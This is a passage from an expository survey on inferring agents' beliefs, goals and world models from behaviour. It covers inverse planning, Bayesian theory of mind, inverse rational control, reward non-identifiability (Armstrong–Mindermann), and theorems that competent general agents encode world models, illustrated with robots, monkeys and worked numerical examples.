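The good-regulator theorem applies to deterministic systems, and its 2025 paper describes the extension to stochastic ones as "not obvious". For example, a regulator with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, wherever it starts, has about a 37% chance of lasting a million steps, which may be excellent in practice. But the system can always leave any set of good states, so no such set is forward-closed. The regulator therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem's definition, and the theorem can't be used to attribute successful beliefs to it.

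*The Universal Property of Possibilistic Belief Updating* (Virgo, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem by deriving the update rule, including forgetting, that they had stipulated in 2025. The rule is a special case of a construction that applies to many kinds of systems. Each way a controller can keep its surroundings in a good state corresponds to exactly one belief map. Deriving the rule answers the suspicion that they allowed forgetting only to make the theorem work. The beliefs are still sets of possibilities, and the abstract does not give a probabilistic version.

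In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) does allow chance, in both the environment and the agent's choices, and reaches a stronger conclusion about memory. The agents bet on what they will observe if they carry out a given sequence of actions. Nayebi measures their regret, the fraction by which their success rate falls short of the best possible rate.

Suppose a robot has had one of two histories, both ending with the same camera reading. If it now drives, it will get through the door with probability 0.75 after one history and 0.25 after the other. A robot that remembers which history it had can bet correctly on whether it will get through three quarters of the time. A robot whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so it wins half the time on average. That is a third less often than the first robot, so its regret is one third. If a tenth of all the tests are like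 this one, its overall regret is at least one thirtieth. An agent with less regret than that must have a memory that distinguishes some of these histories.

Nayebi's result rules out cases like the doorstop by excluding tests in which the same bet is nearly always right. An agent could pass those tests with a constant answer, which Nayebi describes as a pitfall of the 1970 theorem. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a similar question about agents that must work out the structure of their environment from their own experience.

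Nayebi's tasks are themselves predictions, however, so it is less surprising that they require a predictive memory. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable without being able to predict next week's weather. Nayebi acknowledges that the result depends on the tasks, noting that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

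## How are beliefs and goals inferred from recorded behaviour?

An observer who films the robot at the door gets a list of its actions, and perhaps the robot's camera readings between them. This record doesn't show the robot's internal states or what it would have done after different readings. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists who work with such records use much the same method, often called inverse planning. They assume a planner, meaning a rule that turns beliefs and goals into actions, and work out which beliefs and goals would have made the recorded actions likely.

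### Running a planner backwards

Suppose a monkey can open a box that may contain food. Opening the box costs 1, the food is worth u to the monkey, and the monkey gives probability p to the food being there. Opening has an expected gain of p·u − 1 and leaving the box alone has a gain of 0, so a perfect planner opens whenever p·u > 1. Animals and people make mistakes, however, so observers often assume a softmax planner, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

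P(a | b, r) = exp(β · Q(b, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(b, a′))

Here Q(b, a) is the expected total reward of taking action a with belief b and planning well afterwards, if the reward is r. The monkey chooses at random when β = 0, and it makes fewer mistakes as β increases.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around. For a record of actions a₁, a₂ and so on,

P(b₁, r | actions) = η · P(b₁, r) · P(a₁ | b₁, r) · P(a₂ | b₂, r) · …

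The observer calculates b₂ from b₁ by Bayesian filtering, using the sensor value the monkey received. If the observer can't see the sensor values, they have to average over the possible ones. The observer gets most of their information from the probability of the monkey's action, although the monkey should never treat its own action as evidence about the food.

The table compares four combinations of belief and desire, all with β = 2. The observer first gives each a probability of 1/4, then sees the monkey open the box once.

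| p | u | p·u | Chance of opening | Probability after one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

Suppose the monkey faces the same choice, with the same starting belief, on a hundred days, and opens the box on 73 of them. The top and bottom rows become very improbable. The probabilities of the two middle rows rise to 1/2 each and stay there however many more days the observer records, because p and u affect the monkey's choice only through their product. The observer therefore can't tell whether the monkey is unsure of the food and wants it a lot, or is nearly sure of it and wants it less.

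### Separating belief from desire

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, illustrate this trade-off between belief and desire with Harold, a student who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Harold probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. This second explanation becomes more plausible if he turns up at midnight on a Saturday. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

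An experimenter can test which explanation is right by showing the monkey that the food is in the box and raising the cost of opening it. Once the monkey has seen the food, p is 1 under either explanation, and the monkey should open the box whenever the cost is below u. At a cost of 1 it would still open the box in both cases, but at a cost of 2, a monkey with u = 3 usually opens it and a monkey with u = 1.67 usually doesn't.

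Varying the cost while the box stays shut reveals only the product. Both monkeys become indifferent at a cost of 1.5. But the two experiments together give the belief as a ratio:

p = (cost at which the monkey is indifferent with the box shut) / (cost at which it is indifferent with the food in view)

The ratio is 1.5/3 = 0.5 for one monkey and 1.5/1.67 = 0.9 for the other. It is still right if each unit of cost bothers the monkey twice as much as the observer supposes, since both costs then halve. It is wrong if showing the food changes more than the monkey's belief. For example, seeing the food might make the monkey hungrier, or the monkey might enjoy finding out what is in a closed box.

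Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also produce the same behaviour when actions vary by degree. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, look for this ambiguity in sensorimotor tasks, where a person perceives something imprecisely and responds with a movement. In a simplified example, someone who always turns nine tenths of the way towards a sound hears one 30 degrees to the left and turns 27 degrees. Perhaps they expect sounds to come from near the front, with a prior variance nine times that of their hearing error, so Bayes' rule shrinks every estimate by a tenth. Or perhaps they have no such expectation but dislike turning, and minimise (a − h)² + a²/9, where h is the direction of the sound and a is the angle they turn. No recording of turns towards sounds of this kind could distinguish these explanations.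 Letting the person see the source would distinguish them, because someone who only had the expectation would then turn the full 30 degrees.

In these tasks each response ends the trial, so the action doesn't affect any later hidden state. To infer a person's beliefs and costs, an observer has to solve the person's decision problem again for every guess about them, which takes a lot of computation. Straub and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network once, in about ten minutes, to give the best action for any combination of beliefs and costs. The observer can then draw 20,000 samples from the posterior in ten seconds for a typical set of 60 trials. The samples show which combinations of prior belief and cost are consistent with the data, which a single best estimate would not show.

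### Bayesian theory of mind

People attribute beliefs and desires to one another without such experiments. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people do this by something like inverse planning.

In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find it, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

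Walking round the building shows the student what is at the far spot, as opening the box shows the monkey what is inside. The observer then knows what the student believes about the spot, so his turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. His detour makes sense only if he hoped for something he liked better than either. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, he might have liked Korean food best or thought that the Mexican truck was elsewhere. The model's inferences and the participants' were both weaker in that case.

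In the model, the student solves a POMDP with a softmax planner. He sees everything in his line of sight, updates his belief by Bayes' rule and incurs a small penalty for each step. Walking changes his view and his position, which he knows, but it doesn't move the trucks. The hidden state is therefore fixed, so filtering needs only its correction step.

Sixteen people watched animations of the student's path in 73 scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had originally believed about the far spot. The design produced 78 scenarios, but the researchers excluded five from the analysis because no belief or desire could make the path rational. In a second experiment, the participants knew the student's preferences but couldn't see the three food carts, and had to work out from his path which cart was where. This experiment had 19 scenarios, each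 with six possible arrangements of the carts.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three other models. The first assumes that the student always knows where everything is, and the second assumes that walking takes no effort. The third uses only features of the motion, such as whether the student moves towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement.

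| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out uncertainty or the effort of walking ruined the predictions about beliefs and weakened those about desires, as one would expect if people infer the two together. The motion features, with ten weights fitted to the judgements, did as well as the full model on beliefs, but their predictions fell mostly into two clusters and missed the differences within each. The correlation of 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Among scenarios of the same type, the model's predictions had no significant relation to people's ratings.

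A larger limitation is that the experiments don't test whether people's attributions are true, because the students were triangles on a screen and had no actual beliefs or desires. The experiments are still good evidence that people attribute beliefs and desires roughly as inverse planning would.

### Inverse rational control

The student may be wrong about which truck is behind the building, but he knows how the campus works. An animal may be wrong about how its surroundings change as well as about their current state. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) aim to infer an agent's reward and its attributed model κ together, assuming that the agent acts rationally given a model that may be mistaken.

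The task has two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. A coloured light on each box gives a noisy hint about whether the box contains food. The agent can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest at a place in between. When the agent opens a box, it learns whether there is food inside and takes any it finds, which changes the hidden state. Whether or not there was food, the agent's belief that the box contains food drops to zero, then climbs again over time.

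They simulated an agent with wrong beliefs about how often food comes and goes:

| Chance per step | Real value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

If we leave out the lights, we can calculate how these errors affect the agent's belief. One step after emptying box 1, the agent gives new food a probability of 0.2, when the correct figure is 0.15. After five steps it gives 0.55 instead of 0.50. In the long run, however, its belief levels off at 2/3, when it should level off at 3/4. So the agent should be too eager to return soon after emptying a box, and a little too pessimistic about a box it has left alone for a long time. An observer can use such patterns in the timing of visits to estimate the agent's assumptions.

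The observer knows the real rates, the agent's actions and its sensor values over 5,000 steps, but not its assumptions or its costs. The algorithm starts with a guess at these and repeats two steps:

1. Using the current guess, calculate how probable each course of beliefs is, given the actions and sensor values.
2. Adjust the guess so that the recorded actions, and the changes of belief that would lead to them, become more probable.

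The first step is necessary because Wu and colleagues round beliefs to a limited number of levels and let them drift at random between neighbouring levels, so the sensor values don't determine the beliefs exactly. The procedure, called expectation-maximisation, improves the fit with every round, but it can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The estimates came out close to the agent's true parameters. A second simulated agent with the estimated parameters pressed the button, travelled and rested about as often as the original. This similarity is only limited evidence that the estimates are right, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour when their effects offset each other. The remaining errors seem to offset each other in this way. In the published comparison, the estimates overstate how often food appears in the agent's model, understate how often it disappears,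 and overstate the cost of pressing the button. An agent that expects more food should open the boxes more often, and the higher cost cancels that out.

In this task the observer sees every sensor value that the agent receives. With a real animal, part of the noise arises in its nervous system, where the observer cannot record it. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore let the observer see only the state of the world and the actions. Their simulated agent has to steer to a "firefly" that flashes once on the ground and vanishes. There are no landmarks, and the agent can judge its speed only roughly, from the moving texture of the ground. The hidden state is the agent's position relative to the firefly, and every movement changes it.

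The algorithm samples possible sequences of sensor values and looks for the parameters that make the recorded path most probable on average over those samples. Kwon and colleagues first train one network to act well under any model in the family, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every guess at the parameters. They recovered parameters close to the true ones from 500 paths of about 5 to 15 steps each.

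The agents in both studies were rational planners of the kind the algorithm assumes. Recovering their parameters therefore shows that the algorithm works when that assumption holds, but not that animals plan this way.

### What remains open when the beliefs are known

Most work on inferring goals avoids the trade-off by assuming that the agent's model is correct. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have a closely related method for estimating people's preferences from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and includes an example with ten states and two actions. The reward, the beliefs about transitions and the discount factor add up to 211 unknowns, which the observer has to infer from ten numbers describing the agent's behaviour. Assuming that the agent knows the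 true transition probabilities removes 200 of the unknowns.

Even then the behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Take any function g of the state and define

r̃(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ · Σ κ(h′ | h, a) · g(h′) − g(h)

where the sum runs over h′. On average, whatever r̃ adds when the agent enters a state, it takes away again at the next step. The total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, so r and r̃ lead to the same behaviour.

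For example, suppose a robot can see the door clearly but otherwise has the same numbers as the robot that always waits, with a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the door open and a penalty of 0.5 for each push. Suppose also that g is 10 for an open door and 0 for a shut one. Under r̃, an open door brings no reward in itself, but pushing a shut door brings −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.7. One observer may say that the robot wants the door open, and another that it doesn't care about open doors but likes pushing shut ones, yet both predict exactly the same actions.

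A robot that pushes a door may want it open or may love pushing. If the door is jammed and the robot knows it, a robot that wants the door open should give up, while one that loves pushing should go on forever. So it helps to watch an agent in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. But a robot that wants the door open and doesn't know about the jam will also push for a while, and the observer may conclude that it loves pushing.

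The opposite approach is to assume that the goal is known and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025), another of the survey's examples, did this with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the directions in which players serve reveal what they believe about their chances with each kind of serve. The researchers still had to restrict the form these beliefs could take.

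An observer who only wants to make predictions often doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend better routes. Some predictions about new environments are also the same for every reward that fits the data, as Rawat and Rust point out, but others, such as those about the jammed door, depend on which of these rewards is chosen.

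### The Armstrong–Mindermann result

All of these methods assume a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer the planner as well. In their framework, the planner includes all of people's failings, such as forgetting things, planning only a few steps ahead and holding false beliefs. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy π, so further observation would add nothing. The states are visible, but the result extends to hidden ones if one treats the whole history as the state.

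A planner ρ is any function that takes a reward r and returns a policy. A pair (ρ, r) fits the observed policy π if ρ(r) = π. The basic theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner makes them fit, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, since most of these planners look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

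| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | It hates everything it does |

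They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. A program that outputs a fitting pair needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward and output π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few lines are also enough to turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of the behaviour can be. These pairs include the goal of doing exactly what one does, which also appears in the proof of the specification theorem.

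A separate argument starts from a sensible pair (ρ, r), the explanation a thoughtful person would give, in which the agent pursues r fairly competently. Define −ρ as the planner that does with any reward what ρ would do with its negative. Then −ρ applied to −r also gives π, and the description is only two minus signs longer. The observer therefore cannot tell from simplicity alone whether people want food, friends and sleep and are fairly good at getting them, or want to avoid these things and are very bad at it.

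Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair must specify how much of a mistake each choice is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how much of each price reflected the person's taste. Views about what is rational also differ between cultures and change within a person's life, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't contain the answer.

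The conjecture is plausible but matters less than the argument about minus signs, which requires no judgement about what is sensible. Both depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name, although that would only move the assumption about which pair is sensible into the language.

If a machine tries to help someone whose planner is unknown, then whatever the machine does, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's shortfall at least half of the worst possible one.

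### Which assumptions would be enough?

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help by itself. We can treat a collection of environments as one large environment whose first step leads to one of them. The agent then has a single large policy, and the same three degenerate pairs fit it. We could infer from the jammed door that the robot wanted it open only because we assumed that the robot plans competently in both cases.

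Fairly weak assumptions rule out the worst explanations. If planners do better than chance, the agent can't hate everything it does, and its planner and reward can't both be negated. If rewards depend only on outcomes, the agent can't simply want to do what it does. If the reward makes some difference to behaviour, the agent can't want nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and couldn't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The three assumptions above don't settle harder cases, such as whether someone on a diet who orders cake wanted it or lacked self-control.

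In practice, researchers choose a specific planner. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume that the agent is optimal, that it follows a softmax rule, or that it maximises a combination of reward and randomness. The third assumption suits an agent that knows it makes mistakes and prefers a slower route with room for error to a faster one where one slip would have serious consequences.

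If the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred goals are wrong too. An algorithm that assumes competence will infer that a beginner who keeps pulling a bad lever likes that lever. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the agent improves. They consider learners whose average shortfall goes to zero over time, and learners whose behaviour approaches a softmax policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward in these settings, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

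Another assumption concerns how much effort it takes the agent to get information. Someone who ignores a warning light may think it unreliable, not care about the danger, or find it too much trouble to look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats agents that choose how closely to observe, where greater precision takes more effort, and infers both their goals and how much that effort matters to them. Its examples include searching for something and waiting to detect a change. In its main setting, the agent's choice of sensor affects only what it sees, as when the robot turned its draft sensor towards the door. Eye movements are an everyday example. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which people watch two places for events of uncertain timing. Where they look next depends more on their changing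 beliefs about the two places than on the image in front of them.

Before assuming a planner, an observer has to know which part of the scene is the agent and what counts as one of its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from data in which somebody has already labelled the agent and its actions. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) tries to do without these labels by having a learning system detect another agent in its environment and reconstruct that agent's policy. It assumes that the environment is fully visible, so it does not yet handle hidden states.

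Researchers can also check assumptions about the planner against the behaviour of people who have been told what to aim for. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* does this with a task that players can perform using either of two control objectives.

*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* simulates both objectives to find features of the movements that distinguish them. It then tests the method on human players instructed to use one objective or the other, and can tell from their movements which instruction they received. After this check, it applies the method to monkeys, which can't be instructed, relying on the finding that humans and monkeys behaved similarly under matched conditions. The players' actions change the state of the thing they are balancing, so the task involves controlling a changing world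 as well as observing it.

### Evidence from inside the system

An observer who could measure the monkey's belief directly would need only one of the two experiments with the box. If p is 0.5 and the monkey is indifferent at a cost of 1.5, the food must be worth 3. For this reason, *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) combines inverse rational control with recordings of neural activity. The method first infers from behaviour what the agent should believe at each moment, then looks for neural activity that changes with those beliefs. It was tested on simulated agents in a foraging task, where the result could be compared with the truth.

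In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, researchers recorded wirelessly from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they moved freely between places that offered rewards. The longer a monkey waited, the better its chance of a reward. A compressed summary of the neural activity predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true state of the task did. This is some evidence that the monkeys acted on their own estimate of the situation, which could differ from the facts.

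Such recordings narrow down the planner, because an explanation has to fit the brain activity as well as the actions. They don't remove every ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Suppose a signal in the brain is always strongest for the option the monkey then chooses. An observer would naturally call the signal the option's value, but the recording would look the same if the signal were the option's badness and the monkey picked the worst option. To reject that second description, the observer still has to assume that monkeys tend to go after what they want.

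## Can an agent's model of the world be recovered by giving it many goals?

An observer who can tell the robot what to do is better placed to infer its beliefs than one who can only film it. With inverse planning, the observer has to guess the robot's goal, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred beliefs. If the robot accepts instructions, the observer can set the goal, see what the robot chooses, and work out which model of the world would make that choice a good one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this works for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

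### The theorem

The environment has finitely many states h, which the agent can see. An action a leads from h to h′ with a fixed probability P(h′ | h, a). There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, and turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or several such sequences joined by "or". Its depth d is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to be rational, only competent. For every goal up to depth d, it must satisfy

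P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest P(success) that any policy could achieve)

where δ is the failure rate. According to the theorem, the agent's policy then determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals.

### Bracketing one probability

Suppose the robot can see whether the door is open and can close it again, and a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8. The observer doesn't know this number. They give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

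- push first, and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes at a shut door, or
- wait first, and then have it open on more than k of them.

The opening action doesn't count as one of the ten trials. It only commits the robot to one half of the goal. After that, all the robot can do is keep closing the door and pushing it, and chance decides the rest. The best opening action is therefore the one that commits it to the likelier half:

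| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | Wait |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | Wait |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | Push |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | Push |

The observer sees only the last column. Suppose the robot is optimal. Because it waits at k = 7, the probability of more than seven openings must be at least one half, so p is at least 0.74. Because it pushes at k = 8, the probability of at most eight openings must also be at least one half, so p is at most 0.84. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the k at which the robot switches and divides by the number of trials, which gives 0.75. With 100 trials, the robot would switch at 80, and p would have to lie between 0.794 and 0.804.

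A less competent robot may choose the worse half. If δ is 0.5, it may choose one half even when the other is twice as likely, so a switch at 8 shows only that p is between 0.68 and 0.88. Ten trials make a goal of depth 21, because each trial has two sub-goals and the opening action adds one. For this depth and failure rate, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.18.

The observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and next state. They only need to ask for the robot's first action, so they never have to watch the door open.

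The procedure can miss rare events. With 100 trials, an optimal agent gives the same answers for every probability below about 0.7%, so the observer can't tell whether an event happens once in a thousand attempts or never.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices on one-step goals can't show how large any single probability is. If the robot only ever has to have the door open at the next step, its choice to push shows that pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting, but both might work nearly always or hardly ever.

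### What the experiment recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the door, the observer could ask the robot to choose between ten openings in a row, which have probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, and k failures in a row, which have probability 0.2ᵏ. The robot prefers one failure to ten openings, but prefers ten openings to two failures. The observer therefore sets k to 1.5, halfway between one and two failures, and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)¹·⁵ to estimate the probability of opening the door as 0.79.

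The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average. The method is therefore more promising in practice than we would expect from the theorem alone.

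However, the agents already had explicit models, which they had estimated from their experience and used to plan. The algorithm used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model from a policy, but not that an agent built without a model acquires one. The errors in the table also stop falling at around depth 50, presumably because the remaining error is mostly the agents' own. With 500 steps of experience, an agent's model is poor, and deeper questions only recover that poor model more precisely.

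### How many goals does the agent need to master?

The theorem's assumption becomes very hard to satisfy as goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent looks only at the present state and is not optimal, then for any fixed level below 1, its failure rate reaches or exceeds that level at some depth. Small shortfalls multiply across tasks, so an agent that does each of 69 similar tasks 99% as well as possible completes the whole series less than half as often as an optimal agent.

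Lu and colleagues therefore check the agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In a 625-cell maze, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The check compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, which the observer must already know, so it can test a model of the world but can't discover one. Lu and colleagues also show that where the agent performs badly, an observer can construct a wrong model under which the same behaviour looks competent.

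An observer needs far fewer goals if they can see the values the agent assigns to its actions as well as its choices. Many learning programs store the expected total reward Q(h, a) of each action in each state. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) solve for the transition probabilities that make these values consistent with one another. Suppose the robot's value for an open door is 10, its value for a shut door is 5, and its value for pushing a shut door is 9. Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the push opening the door. If the values already include the reward and the discount for the next step, then 10p + 5(1 − p) = 9, so p is 0.8.

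More possible next states mean more unknowns, and each new goal adds an equation. For environments that involve chance, the general guarantee needs as many goals as there are states, but in practice fewer were often enough. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, four when wind disturbed them, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. A simulated two-jointed arm had only four goals, all about the position of its fingertip, but the recovered model also predicted the speed of its joints. Letcher and colleagues trained policies entirely inside this model, and those policies were close to optimal at reaching a target speed, a task the original agent had never been given.

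In another task, one agent had goals about a car's position and another had goals about its speed. The models extracted from them were almost the same, and about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Both agents may have learned the same mistakes, or the extraction method may have introduced the same mistakes into both models. The method also requires agents that store such values and can see the state.

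### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds in partly observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these environments and to agents that choose at random.

A random agent chooses between the two halves of the goal with probabilities that can vary with k. It may wait with probability 0.6 at one value of k and 0.3 at the next. The observer must know these probabilities to find the largest k at which the agent still favours "more than k". In one of Cifuentes's examples, p is 0.35, there are 20 trials, and the failure rate is 0.2. The chance of at most k successes is 0.245 for k = 5, 0.417 for k = 6, 0.601 for k = 7 and 0.762 for k = 8. A random agent can meet the bound while favouring either half when this chance is between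 0.375 and 0.625. It must favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, but may favour either at 6 and 7. The observer's estimate of p is therefore 5/20, 6/20 or 7/20, depending on the agent. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate would have to switch between 6 and 7.

A random agent's failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that chooses every opening action by tossing a fair coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about p.

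Hidden states seem to pose a harder problem. In another of Cifuentes's examples, two places look identical, but an agent must take different actions in them to reach a third. A deterministic agent that reacts only to what it sees takes the same action in both places and never reaches the third. An agent that picks its actions at random eventually reaches it with probability 1.

The proof uses the same trick. Suppose someone covers the robot's camera and gives it the ten-trial goal. The robot makes its opening choice and then pushes, pulls and waits at random. Eventually it will have pushed at a shut door ten times, although it can't tell which pushes those were. Those pushes still count toward the goal, and each opens the door with probability 0.8. The robot's chances of success are therefore the same as when it could see, and its best opening action still switches at k = 8.

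Here the observer recovers how the door responds to pushes. In terms of interpretation maps, this corresponds to the model κ, not to a belief ψ(m) about whether the door is open now. The blindfolded robot may have no idea whether the door is open, and may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has.

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and explains how much it depends on the choice of goals. The goals refer to the real door, and there is no time limit. If the goals referred only to the camera's output, and the covered camera always returned "dark", every behaviour would be equally good and the observer would learn nothing. A penalty for delay could also invalidate the result, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

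Cifuentes also proves that the agent needs to master far fewer goals. The ten-trial goal joins all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures with "or", but goals that join only two sequences, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, are enough to recover the model of a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half. The error in the recovered model then falls roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of trials.

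*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* reaches a conclusion about memory similar to Nayebi's, for agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. If identical-looking doors open when pushed in one building and when pulled in another, a robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches a door in one building than in the other. Its memory therefore distinguishes the buildings, but an observer may not be able to read the probabilities from it. That also requires the memory to be enough to predict how well each action would do at additional one-step goals.

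### Does the agent believe what the observer recovers?

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

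A robot could answer the questions about the door from a table with eleven entries: "wait" for k from 0 to 7 and "push" for k from 8 to 10. An observer who knows some probability theory can calculate from this table that p is between 0.74 and 0.84. But the table has no entry for p, and the robot can't use it to predict the next push.

The proof needs competence at only n goals for each transition, and a table of this kind can hold n answers. A table that covers every possible goal is unrealistic, though. As Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical agent could store an answer to each. An agent that handles them all probably calculates its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This argument is separate from the proof, but it is a good reason to look for an internal representation,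 for example by probing a network's activations.

We also can't use the theorem to detect a false belief. It assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the model it recovers has to be approximately right. The robot whose arm has lost its motor never opens the door. At k = 7 it still waits first, which commits it to opening the door more than seven times, so it always fails, although pushing first would have guaranteed success. Because its failure rate is 1, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

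Richens and colleagues describe a variant that does cover this robot. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to the agent's own model, whether or not that model is true. The observer can then recover the agent's model by asking the same questions, with the same bound on the error. The broken robot switches at k = 8, so the observer attributes to it a model in which a push opens the door with probability about 0.8. This is much closer to what people mean by a belief, but the variant assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

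Even then, the result is not a consistent interpretation, because the questions test only the robot's opening actions. A robot could answer all of them as if p were 0.8 but, in its ordinary work, update its belief after a push as if p were 0.5. To rule this out, an observer would have to check how the robot's internal state changes with each sensor value, or test many more of its choices.

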